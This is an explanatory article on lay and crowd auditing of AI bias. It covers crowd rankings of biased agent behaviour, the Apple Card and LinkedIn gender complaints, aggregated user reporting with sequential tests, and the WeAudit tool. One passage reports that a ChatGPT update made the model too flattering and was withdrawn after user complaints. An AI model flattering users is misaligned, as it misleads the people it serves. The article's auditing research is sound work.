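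The atlas team added a small penalty that pulls extreme scores towards zero. To measure uncertainty, they resampled their participants 500 times, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the ranking each time. A case counted as high or low priority only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely above or below zero.

By this standard, 36 cases ranked reliably higher than average and 34 reliably lower. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, an average of 17 cases passed the same test, so as many as a quarter of the 70 may have passed by chance. The other 236 cases were not reliably above or below average, and a difference of 20 ranks in the middle of the list means little.

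### How weak agreement produces a firm ranking

The researchers showed 30 of the pairs to many participants to measure agreement. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet the crowd as a whole produced more firm rankings than chance would.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that in every pair, each person independently has the same probability *p* of choosing the case that most people favour. Two people agree if both choose it or neither does, so

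p² + (1 − p)² = 0.529

This gives a *p* of about 0.62. One person chooses the favoured case 62% of the time, but a majority of 25 people does so about 89% of the time, because individual differences tend to cancel out. The true agreement rate could plausibly be between 51.0% and 55.1%, which would put the majority's figure between 76% and 95%.

Real preferences probably vary more from pair to pair. The agreement rate would also be 52.9% if people were evenly divided on nine pairs out of ten and 88% favoured the same case in the tenth. A larger crowd would then show a clear preference in the tenth pair but remain split on the others.

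Mathematicians have studied this effect since the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such results as showing that crowds can be wise "in suitable circumstances". In Condorcet's version, if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the crowd grows. The majority becomes almost certain to be wrong if each person is more likely to be wrong.

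The 62% in the calculation is the chance that a person chooses the *favoured* case, which may not be the more harmful one. Suppose case A does more harm, but 62% of people choose case B because the stereotype in A seems true to them. One person would choose A 38% of the time, a majority vote of 25 people would choose it 11% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people would choose it less than 1% of the time. As with LLM judges that share a blind spot, adding people makes the result more stable but not more correct. The narrow confidence interval around a low-ranked case can't show whether people judged it well or shared a prejudice.

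### What moved a case up the list

| Case | Largest difference between groups | Size | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview | 13 of 20 Pacific Islander characters joined a conversation; no White or Asian ones did | 0.65 | 1 |
| Rash | 18 of 20 Asian characters used the app; no Pacific Islander or Native American ones did | 0.90 | 12 |
| Stranger at the door | 16 of 20 women set off a siren; 3 of 20 men did | 0.65 | 29 |
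| Name tag at a class | All 20 non-binary characters made their own; 10 of 20 men did | 0.50 | 276 |
| Fishing tournament | 17 of 20 Native American characters went to the visitors' tent first; 4 of 20 Hispanic ones did | 0.65 | 278 |
| Bedtime reading | 17 of 20 very conservative characters read an extra page; 8 of 20 liberal ones did | 0.45 | 306 |

The job interview and the fishing tournament both concern race and have the same demographic parity difference, yet they ranked 277 places apart. The size of the difference had almost no correlation with priority across all the race cases (0.04) or the gender cases (0.06). Larger differences tended to rank higher only for political ideology, with a modest correlation of 0.26. An automated test that sorted cases by the size of this difference would therefore have produced a very different list.

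Participants gave higher priority to cases with higher stakes, as rated separately by two people. They also prioritised cases in which every member of a group made the same choice, and this effect remained after the researchers adjusted for stakes and the size of the demographic parity difference. Some participants found such uniformity implausible. A demographic parity difference of 0.50 could mean that 15 of 20 characters in one group and 5 of 20 in the other chose an action, or that 20 and 10 did. The metric is the same in both cases, although in the second everyone in one group made the same choice.

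In 42.5% of comparisons, participants said the situation had decided their choice, but the survey's broad categories, such as work or shopping, explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. High-priority cases appeared in 16 of the 17 categories. Participants seem to have reacted to details that the categories don't capture, so an auditor who examined only traditionally sensitive areas would have missed many of the cases participants cared about.

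The measured factors, including stakes, uniformity and the size of the difference, together explained 30% of the variation. The rest could reflect unmeasured features or noise, and there must be considerable noise because two people agreed so rarely.

### Stereotypes that seemed believable

The first 199 participants could also explain their choices. Alexander and colleagues analysed 451 usable explanations from 88 of them, covering 102 cases. Participants had read that the characters were simulated, but some still treated the results as claims about real people. They considered whether a person's group was a legitimate reason for the choice and whether the result matched what they expected of that group.

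In 40 explanations, participants objected that a case repeated a stereotype, and in another 78 they found the result arbitrary or distorted. But in 28 they considered it realistic and tended to pass over those cases. One person accepted the case of the stranger at the door because "it definitely fits that a woman would choose to use the siren". Another objected that the same case made women seem frightened of anyone who rang the bell. The researchers found such opposing readings of 31 cases.

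Some participants reported a case because it broke a stereotype. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did, one person thought the numbers must be wrong, since "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". Prejudice can therefore raise a case's rank as well as lower it. The researchers counted only nine explanations of this kind, and 13 that used a stereotype to defend a result. These counts show that it happens, but not how often it affected the ranking, because people don't always write down their real reasons.

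Accepting a realistic difference can be reasonable. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices with published research on real people and found that all six differences they could check went in the same direction as in the research. Women, for example, do evacuate more often than men, and Li and colleagues argue that a flood-planning simulation might need to keep this difference. In their abstract, they also describe the model's differences as much larger than the real ones, but in their methods section they say they couldn't compare sizes.

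Even an accurate group average is a poor basis for an agent's decisions on behalf of one person. A conservative who likes filling in forms online gains nothing from an agent that waits for the paper version because other conservatives might prefer it. Crowd judgements of realism are also unreliable, since participants sometimes accepted a result only because it was familiar.

### Why gender cases ranked lowest

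Participants gave cases about gender identity significantly lower priority than those about race or politics, even when every character in a group made the same choice. Alexander and colleagues say their results don't establish why. Participants' explanations suggest possible reasons. They mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their comments on race cases, but in only 7% of those on gender cases. Many found it plausible that non-binary people would seek privacy, some out of sympathy. One suggested discrimination might make non-binary people feel safer in their own cars. A few participants rejected the idea of non-binary identity.

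A sympathetic explanation can make a stereotype harder to recognise. Some non-binary people do avoid crowded restrooms for good reason, but a model that makes every non-binary character avoid them portrays a varied group as all equally wary. The researchers cite earlier findings that people recognise flattering or protective stereotypes as prejudice less often than hostile ones.

The scenarios may also have contributed to the low ranking, because GPT-5.4 wrote each one for a single characteristic. Participants never saw the same name-tag story with Black characters in place of non-binary ones. Swapping the groups while keeping the story and the numbers the same would show how much of the low ranking was due to gender.

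### Recognising a group and putting it first

*Beyond Bias Detection*, by Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, reports a study in which 110 participants each judged up to three of 13 government systems, such as those that allocate public housing or look for immigration fraud. Participants first watched a short video on AI bias and saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker audited a hiring system. For each system, they named the groups it might harm and then the one developers should focus on most to limit bias, which allows a comparison between recognising harm and prioritising it.

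In 81.5% of the answers, participants named at least one group that the researchers had listed as at risk, but on average they named only about half of the listed groups. They seldom missed race or national origin, but they named gender in only half of the cases where the researchers expected it, and parents in 29%.

The groups respondents recognised as harmed differed somewhat from the groups they put first. Veterans and parents made up a larger share of the answers about harm than of the answers about priority, while people with low incomes made up a larger share of the answers about priority. Jackson and colleagues conclude that being aware of a bias doesn't automatically lead people to act on it.

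The evidence for this gap is weak. The researchers compared the two sets of answers using a chi-squared test with standardised residuals, which measure how far each count is from what one would expect if both sets followed the same pattern. Analysts usually look for residuals of at least 2 in either direction, and the largest one reported is 1.52. The researchers reported no overall p-value. Participants could also name several groups at risk in one question but had to choose a single most important group in the other. Someone who considered both poor people and veterans at risk, and chose poor people, would add to the apparent gap without having overlooked either group.

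Participants in this study named gender identity as a possible source of harm, but the researchers had not listed it for any of the 13 systems, so the analysis counted those answers as errors. In the atlas, where participants had to choose one case over another, gender identity ranked last. The two sets of participants judged very different material, but the contrast suggests that people may readily agree that a group could be harmed and still rank it below others when they have to choose.

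The atlas can't separate these steps. A participant who passed over the name-tag case may have seen no bias in it, or may have seen the bias but thought the other case was more urgent. The researchers could have found out by asking whether each case was a problem before asking which was more urgent. A forced choice also always puts one case below the other, so even the lowest-ranked case could be harmful.

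### Keeping dissent visible

A single ranking is convenient for a company that can investigate only 30 cases, but it can hide a minority's consistent preference. Suppose nine people in ten choose case A over case B 60% of the time, while the tenth, who belongs to the group that B portrays, chooses B 95% of the time. A then wins 54.5% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05), which looks like a near tie among people with weak preferences, even though one group strongly prefers B.

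Fang and colleagues describe versions of the Bradley–Terry model that give each of several populations its own scores. These could reveal such a split but are hard to fit reliably. It would be simpler to record each participant's group and publish separate rankings beside the overall one, along with the written objections. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) warns that developers routinely smooth over disagreements among the people who label data or look for weaknesses, and keep poor records of them. Later users then can't tell how contested a result was.

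Separate rankings require enough people from each group. If 2% of the 500 participants had been non-binary, those ten people would have seen each case about once on average, far too few times to rank the cases. Matching the main audit's roughly 50 comparisons per case would take about 130 non-binary participants making 20 choices each, even if they judged only the 102 gender cases. A general sample will rarely include that many, so an auditor would have to recruit them deliberately.

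Software might supplement a small panel. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that predicts which group a statement may target and how members of that group would rate it. Like IndieLabel, the model needs enough real ratings from the group to learn from, so it can't replace recruitment.

Members of a group don't always object to stereotypes about themselves, either. One participant in the atlas study accepted a result, remarking that "us Conservatives are patient". Alexander and colleagues therefore also suggest asking participants whether they would want an agent to make decisions for them based on their race, rather than whether a difference seems realistic. The researchers have not yet tested whether this would change the ranking.

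## Apple Card and LinkedIn: checking users' suspicions against data

The people who ranked cases for the atlas of AI agents knew how large each difference between groups was, because software had already measured it. Users of a real product usually know only their own result and perhaps that of a friend or spouse. In 2019 married couples compared their credit limits and suspected that the Apple Card was biased against women. In 2025 women on the professional network LinkedIn suspected the same of its feed after they changed their stated gender to male and more people saw their posts. A regulator checked the suspicion about the Apple Card against nearly 400,000 applications, but nobody appears to have published a comparable check of LinkedIn's feed.

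### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched the Apple Card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats most of a married couple's property as shared. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's. According to PaymentsJournal, he added that he and his wife had no separate bank accounts, credit cards or other assets.

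In their study of four cases on Twitter, Li and colleagues collected 2,408 tweets about the Apple Card from 1,687 people. Only 3.65% of the tweets, or about 88, offered evidence, mostly people's accounts of their own applications. One user reported a credit limit 25% higher than their wife's, although she had the same income and a better credit score. Applicants couldn't resubmit an application with only their sex changed, whereas users who later tested Twitter's image cropping could change one feature of a picture and try again.

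Goldman Sachs replied that it did not collect or consider applicants' gender or marital status. Within days it reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

Stories like these could arise without any bias against women. Suppose 100,000 couples apply, and in 1% of them one spouse gets at least ten times the other's credit limit. If the lower limit goes to husbands and wives equally often, 500 wives will have a striking complaint. The other 500 lower limits will go to husbands, who have little reason to join a discussion about bias against women.

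### What the regulator tested

Two days after Hansson's first tweet, the New York State Department of Financial Services said it would investigate. The department looked for two kinds of unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021): disparate treatment, the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, unequal outcomes from a policy that seems neutral.

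The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. Its analysts used regression, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding other factors constant. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of either kind of discrimination. At the department's request, the bank explained its decision for each person who had complained to the department. The reasons included credit scores, income, debts and missed payments, all of which a lender may lawfully consider.

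The department's regression is far better evidence about the system than a few couples' results, and it contradicts the claim that Goldman Sachs gave women lower limits than men with the same record. But outsiders can't check it, because the department published no figures from the regression, no list of the factors it held constant, and no average limits for women and men. It also didn't explain how it identified applicants' sex, which the bank said it had not collected.

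Li and colleagues quote Liz O'Sullivan, who wrote on the technology site TechCrunch that the investigation fell far short of modern standards for auditing algorithms. The criticism is reasonable, given how little the department published. O'Sullivan also expressed "no doubt" that the algorithm discriminated, but did not have access to the data needed to show that it did.

The department did criticise how the bank treated its customers. Federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal, but not the size of a credit limit. Customers who thought their limit was too low had to wait six months to appeal. The bank was under pressure to launch by a set date, and the department thought it seemed unprepared for decisions that would surprise people. The bank could explain every disputed decision to the regulator, so it could presumably have explained those decisions to customers too.

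Goldman Sachs dropped the six-month wait soon after the complaints. Apple's website later described the information used in credit decisions, and in June 2020 the companies started a programme to help refused applicants qualify. More than 70,000 people had joined by the time the department published its findings, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved.

### How spouses with shared finances get different limits

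A couple may share a home, an income and a bank account, but a lender assesses each applicant's own credit history. The department found that spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card. A lender may treat years of payments on different kinds of debt as better evidence of creditworthiness than a perfect record on one card.

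Many couples also share a card by making one spouse an authorised user, who can spend on the account but is generally not legally responsible for the debt. Lenders may give the shared account less weight when that spouse applies for credit. A woman who has used her husband's card for 20 years can therefore have a short credit record, even if she paid half of every bill. The Apple Card did not allow authorised users at the time, so spouses had to apply separately, and many discovered the difference that way.

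### What the legal standard left unexamined

Comparing people with the same credit record can't show whether the records themselves put women at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank gives a $20,000 credit limit to anyone with a long record and $5,000 to anyone with a short one. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have long records, the average limit is $14,000 for men and $11,000 for women. A regression that controls for record length shows no difference, because men and women with equally long records get the same limit.

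Lenders may lawfully use such factors to predict repayment, but the department acknowledged that these factors can still carry past discrimination into present decisions. Before the 1970s, American lenders typically required a woman to find a male co-signer, and women and minorities still generally qualify for less credit at a higher cost than white men. The department also gave the example of payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. They don't usually tell credit agencies when a borrower repays, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. Their borrowers, many of whom are in communities of colour, can therefore damage their credit records by defaulting but usually can't improve them by repaying.

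The investigation therefore answered a narrower question than many of the complaints raised. A calibration test would also have been useful, but the department reported none. Such a test would have compared how reliably women and men with the same score repaid. If women repaid more reliably, a bank that applied the score equally to everyone would still give them too little credit.

### LinkedIn users change their gender

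In August 2025 a LinkedIn executive said that the company had recently begun using large language models to help choose posts for its feed. In the months around this announcement, some frequent users complained that fewer people were seeing their posts. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) describes how the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to publish the same posts as they did. Together, the women had more than 150,000 followers and the men had about 9,400. Gallop's post reached 801 people, while the same post from one of the men reached 10,408.

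Other women then changed their profiles, under the hashtag #WearthePants. The founder Marilynn Joyner changed her stated gender, and her impressions (the number of times LinkedIn displays someone's posts) rose by 238% within a day. Davis mentions no other change to her profile. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, reports a rise of 818% for Lucy Ferguson, who used a different name for 24 hours, and of 220% for Rosie Taylor, who changed only her gender setting. An AFP reporter also tried it and gained thousands of impressions compared with the week before.

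Not everyone had this experience. According to Hinchliffe, Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which Cooper attributed to now appearing to be a Black man.

LinkedIn denied that gender played a part. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, as saying that its systems do not use demographic information to decide how visible a post is. Jain said that they use signals such as a person's position, industry, network and activity, and that side-by-side comparisons of posts are not a reliable measure. According to Davis, the company uses demographic data only for tests, such as checking whether posts from different creators compete on equal terms.

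Like Goldman Sachs's reply, this rules out only the direct use of gender. Hinchliffe points out that if men have an advantage in business, a feed that relies on position and network will pass it on. But changing a gender setting doesn't change a user's position or network, so those factors can't explain a sudden jump in reach, and the users' experiment couldn't have detected their effect. A woman whose posts get less reach because she knows fewer senior people would see no change after switching to "male".

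### Other explanations for the jumps

Several of the women changed their writing as well as the gender on their profiles. According to Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn are changing their account to 'male'*, Megan Cornish reported a 400% rise after also rewriting posts and descriptions in more "agentic" language, which research associates with men. Kamales Lardi did the same and saw a 421% rise, according to Sifted. A woman Davis calls Michelle became "Michael" for a week, wrote more simply and directly, and saw impressions rise by 200%.

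These results could point to a real problem. If the feed promotes a style that people associate with men, many women will lose reach even though the software never uses their gender. In The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, Carol Kulik, a professor at the University of South Australia, expects the algorithm to be sensitive to gendered language but accepts that LinkedIn did not design it to suppress any group. But an experiment that changes both the style and the gender setting can't show which one mattered. Changing the name or photograph adds another possible cause, because readers may respond differently to a man's post, and the software may then show it to more people.

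Timing is another problem. Reach varies from week to week, and people are most likely to try an experiment after an unusually bad period, when their numbers tend to recover anyway. Some participants were posting for the first time in a long while. The feed was also changing for everyone. One man told Davis that his engagement had fallen by about half in a few months, and another told Davis that his reach had more than doubled.

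The experiment was also newsworthy, so a post from a woman wearing a stick-on moustache may attract readers who would ignore her usual career advice. The data ethics consultant Brandeis Marshall told Davis that joining a viral trend can raise engagement.

Finally, people are more likely to publish a striking result. Suppose 1,000 women switch the setting and it has no effect, but ordinary variation doubles the reach of 100 of them and halves that of another 100. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second post about it, readers will see 50 reports of a doubling and ten of a halving. They could wrongly conclude that switching increases reach, even though every report is true.

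### A sound test of the gender setting

To isolate the effect of the gender setting, researchers could recruit several hundred women and men who post regularly on LinkedIn and have them write eight weeks of posts in advance. A computer would randomly choose four weeks for each person to appear as male and four as female. Participants would keep the same name, photograph, writing style and posting times, and would not mention the experiment. The researchers would choose one measure beforehand, such as impressions in a post's first three days, and publish every result. They would leave a gap after each switch in case one week's popularity carried over into the next.

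Switching repeatedly makes luck much easier to rule out. If the setting has no effect, a person who switches once still has a 50% chance of a better second week. With eight weeks, the computer can choose which four weeks are set to male in 70 ways, so the chance that all four turn out better than all four female weeks by luck is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, for a single participant. Names, photographs and wording would each need a separate group of participants who changed only that feature.

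LinkedIn could run such a test on a much larger scale. It has long tested new features by comparing a sample of users who receive them with a control group, and Fortune (2020) reported that the company had begun checking these experiments for unequal effects. It uses the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality, to see how evenly a change distributes things like recommended job listings.

Controlled tests can also detect differences too small for users to notice by comparing their results with a friend's. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created otherwise identical male and female profiles on China's four largest job boards. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, required 0.9% less experience and came from smaller firms. Job boards differ from a social feed, so these results don't predict what a test of LinkedIn would find.

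### Combining individual reports

Most people who suspect bias can't run an experiment, but they can report what happened to them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting such reports about a single AI product, analysing them together and acting on any patterns. They know of no public system in mainstream use that does this for AI. AI incident databases mostly record news events, which are too varied to show how any one product behaves.

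Two American databases show why the analysis matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a financial company to that company, which must respond. This may help the customer, but although academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from such patterns. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) instead look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. They can investigate a pattern without first deciding whether the vaccine caused each person's illness.

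Social media also combine users' reports, but haphazardly. In April 2025 so many users complained that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. That problem affected all kinds of users and made entertaining posts. A fault that gives a small group slightly worse answers has neither advantage. The Apple Card complaint had famous supporters, and Li and colleagues found that the ten users whose tweets about it drew the most likes and retweets had a median of about 123,000 followers.

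### From over-representation to relative risk

A count of reports means little without knowing how many people from each group use the system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, therefore compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. They want to estimate relative risk, which is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users:

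Relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) / relative readiness to report

Readiness to report is the number of reports a group sends, including mistaken ones, for each person harmed. Relative readiness is this ratio divided by the same ratio for all users. The table shows an invented example.

| | Users | People harmed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| All users, including the group | 10,000 | 400 | 100 |

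The group makes up 10% of users but sends 25% of reports, which is 2.5 times its share of users. It sends one report for every two people harmed, compared with one for every four among all users, so it reports harm at twice the overall rate. Dividing 2.5 by 2 gives a relative risk of 1.25, which matches the harm rates of 5% in the group and 4% among all users.

In practice, an analyst wouldn't know the middle column and couldn't work it out from reports alone. The analyst could survey a random sample of users to estimate how many were harmed and how many of those reported it. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume a limit on how much more readily a group reports harm than average. If that limit is twice as readily, an over-representation of 2.5 means a relative risk of at least 1.25. If the group might report three times as readily, 2.5 is no longer evidence of extra harm.

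A campaign such as #WearthePants could, within days, make women much more likely to report harm, raising their share of reports even if the feed stayed the same. Underreporting is harder to notice. A group that expects a company to ignore its complaints might be half as likely as average to report a harm. If that group made up 10% of users and sent 10% of reports, it would seem unaffected by bias even though its members were harmed at twice the average rate.

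The method also needs the group's share of users, which an outside organisation may not have. Relative risk can't show what caused a difference. If women had sent a disproportionate share of accurate reports about low Apple Card limits, that would have shown a pattern in the limits, but an investigator would still have had to find out whether the bank's rules or applicants' credit histories caused it.

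### Testing as reports arrive

Someone watching for harm wants to check the figures after every report, but frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst runs an ordinary 5%-level test at ten evenly spaced points as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with enough checks a false alarm becomes almost certain.

Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the total chance of a false alarm however often someone looks. One of them works like a series of bets. The analyst first chooses how much over-representation to tolerate, based on how much groups might differ in their readiness to report. Each group starts with a score of 1, and every new report multiplies the score by

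1 + λ(x − βp)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the group's share of users, β is the tolerated over-representation and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The real test adjusts λ as it runs, but a fixed value of 1 shows how the test works.

Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and the analyst will tolerate it sending up to 1.5 times that share of reports, or 15%. Each report from the group multiplies its score by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends 15% of reports, gains and losses balance on average, and an alarm set at a score of 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever going off. If the group sends 25 of the first 100 reports, its score reaches about 24 and sets off the alarm.

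Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely, so the threshold has to rise. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10% across 29 groups, each group's score must reach 290 to trigger the alarm. The group in the example would fall short after 100 reports, but would pass with a score of about 590 if it sent 50 of the first 200. For the same relative harm, larger groups trigger the alarm sooner, so harm to a small minority may take the longest to detect.

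### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first applied their tests to real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. By then, researchers knew that young men had the highest risk. The team divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, allowed each group to be over-represented by up to a factor of 2, and processed the reports in the order they arrived. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies confirmed the pattern in young men only later.

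A working system might have raised the alarm sooner than those studies did, but the researchers knew from hindsight to look at myocarditis, age and sex. They also had to estimate the size of each group, because official figures broke down vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together.

For the second test, the researchers used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants rejected by three large American lenders. They counted a rejection as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected reports from these applicants, so the researchers simulated the reports in three ways. They ran each simulation 100 times and recorded the average number of reports the betting test needed to flag a group. They then calculated that group's true relative risk from the full data.

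| Who reports | Reports needed, tolerating 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, tolerating 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The first groups flagged did have a much higher risk than average, even when most reports came from people whose refusal did not count as harmful. Tolerating more over-representation protects better against differences in reporting, but the test needs 11 to 26 times as many reports. Few AI products are likely to attract 16,000 usable complaints about the same problem.

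A faster, more approximate test produced misleading alarms more easily. With a tolerance of 1.6 and reports mostly from people with poor finances, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports. It correctly flagged groups that sent too many reports, but their average relative risk was only 1.05, meaning they had suffered hardly any extra harm.

People can also disagree about what counts as harm. A healthy debt ratio doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, because the applicant may have missed payments. As with the Apple Card, the conclusion depends on which differences between applicants a lender may fairly consider.

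### Answers that only one user sees

People can report a problem only if they notice it. Apple Card customers noticed a difference because spouses could compare their credit limits. A chatbot that adapts to each user gives everyone a different answer, which normally only that user and the company see. Someone who receives cautious career advice can't know whether the chatbot would have given a bolder plan to a man or to a person with a more prestigious surname.

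Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, argue that most bias tests check how a model describes or judges other people, such as job applicants, and leave out the person asking. A model could pass all of these tests and still give some users worse help. The researchers propose sending identical requests from different users and changing only what the model can learn about each user from a name, writing style or direct statement such as "I go to church".

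The researchers tried this with Chilean names that suggest a person's gender and social class, asking three models for advice in nine areas. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest ones concerned work. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, an older model, used a more positive tone with users whose names suggested high status, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards those with low-status names. Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The individual results are tentative because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for the likelihood that some would appear significant by chance.

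The experiment shows that outsiders can find some of this bias without access to anyone's private conversations. But each test was a single message, whereas many chatbots now remember what a user has told them over weeks or months. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems* that some harm develops only as this history builds up. A user might welcome recipes from their own culture at first, then find them reductive when the chatbot keeps returning to the same theme. Another member of the same group might be happy with the same recipes, so a test that averages over the group could miss the problem.

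Cha therefore wants users to be able to mark a harmful answer during the conversation, explain it if they wish, and see whether other people have had similar experiences. These reports would give an aggregated reporting system material that no outside test could produce. They would not help users whose answers seem normal but are worse than other people's. An auditor could find those cases by rerunning requests from conversations that volunteers have donated, with the personal details changed.

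Both methods place the greatest burden on people the system already serves badly. Cha points out that users who don't fit a chatbot's default assumptions have more answers to correct and may have to reveal more about themselves to correct them. A report with enough history for someone else to reproduce the problem might also reveal the user's health, religion or immigration status. People with good reason to keep such details private may not report at all, and their group's share of the reports will then understate the harm.

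## WeAudit and AI-assisted auditing: organising lay auditors

Counting users' reports can reveal that a system fails one group more often than others. To fix the fault, an engineer also needs to know what the user asked for, what the system produced and why the result was harmful. Many users find the harm hard to explain. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people to search an image generator for harmful pictures, and all of them struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why. One noticed that the people in pictures of "poor people" all dressed alike, but couldn't explain what was wrong with that.

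The researchers then built WeAudit, a website that guides people from a first suspicion to a written report. Unlike IndieLabel, which predicts a lay auditor's opinions, WeAudit helps auditors explain their opinions and compare them with other people's.

### Why companies involve users

In 2023 interviews with 12 practitioners, Deng and colleagues asked why companies bring users into audits. Eight of the 12 had used open-source fairness toolkits, which gave them overall measures but no explanation of why an output offended someone. Most had also tested products within their own teams and missed problems that outsiders noticed. One team invented fictional users to broaden its view, but its white members still had to guess what Black artists would think.

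Five of the 12 practitioners wanted users' own words as evidence to persuade colleagues. One said that bad experiences moved business owners far more than numbers did. Three of the 12 did this work on their own initiative, because fairness was not part of their jobs.

A team building software to predict who would donate to an institution realised, after talking to donors from minority backgrounds, that its database consisted mostly of rich white people. This led the team to change how it defined the problem and developed its models. This is one practitioner's account, and it doesn't cover whether the predictions became fairer.

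### How WeAudit works

WeAudit divides an audit into six activities. Auditors can go back to an earlier one whenever a discussion or a new picture gives them an idea.

1. Explore: The auditor types a request for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone short of ideas can open one of 50 examples from expert audits, each with an explanation of the harm and a suggestion to think of something similar that affects the auditor or people they care about. Another page shows which groups and harms other auditors have reported most and least.
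2. Inspect: The auditor looks at the pictures, usually comparing the results of two requests side by side. A sidebar keeps earlier requests and their pictures.
3. Reflect: The auditor considers whether the results could harm someone, drawing on personal experience.
4. Report: A form asks what the auditor observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. The auditor also labels the harm and the affected group, and can tick a box to say that the report concerns their own identity or people they know.
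5. Discuss: The report appears on a forum, where others can add evidence or disagree.
6. Verify: Other people rate whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its author considers the pictures harmful. Those who don't understand choose a reason, such as poor writing or a mismatch with the pictures.

The question about what a corrected picture would look like is mainly meant to clarify the complaint. Someone who can't say why the pictures of poor people seem wrong may still be able to write that the people in them should wear different kinds of clothes. The box about identity lets a company give extra weight to first-hand reports without collecting detailed personal data.

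### What 45 students reported

Deng and colleagues tested the site with 45 students from two classes at an American university. The study lasted three weeks, but the only organised part was a single session with 40 minutes of auditing. Using the forum was optional for the rest of the time. The students submitted 164 reports, and 17 students wrote a total of 62 comments.

Most reports concerned familiar kinds of bias. Of the 205 labels for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Of the 167 labels for harms, 56% were for stereotypes and 24% for erasing a group. Nobody submitted a report labelled with both age and sexual orientation, or with both education and disability.

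Comparison seems to have helped people notice problems, since 74% of the reports compared the results of different requests. A participant from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Another report compared the houses of white and African American people, and a commenter described the white people's houses as huge and the African American people's houses as small and dark.

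However, comparing two small sets of pictures can mislead. Suppose each request produces six pictures and the generator draws women half the time for both. The two sets would still differ by at least three women, such as five against two, about 15% of the time by chance. WeAudit's form doesn't prompt auditors to repeat their requests, so a developer would have to repeat them before treating such a report as evidence of a systemic inequality.

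The examples influenced what people found. Participants who opened more of them submitted more reports for each request they tried (a correlation of 0.77), although keen participants may have done more of both. Some reports closely copied the examples. After viewing one about "unprofessional hairstyles", a student reported a problem with "unprofessional head-shots". The page of neglected topics partly countered this. Of the 45 students, 12 said that it or the list of popular topics had pushed them towards less explored subjects, including one who investigated disability for this reason.

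Deng and colleagues write that participants found previously undetected biases, but the researchers did not run automated tests on the same generator for comparison. The study is stronger evidence that lay people can document bias with the right support than that they find bias automated tests miss.

### Whether others understood the reports

The researchers paid 84 people on Prolific to verify the reports. On average, about 80% of those who read a report understood why its author found the pictures harmful. People can understand a complaint without agreeing with it, so this figure is weak evidence of how many reports were right. When readers didn't understand a report, it was usually because the writing was unclear, and dozens of reports were hard to interpret.

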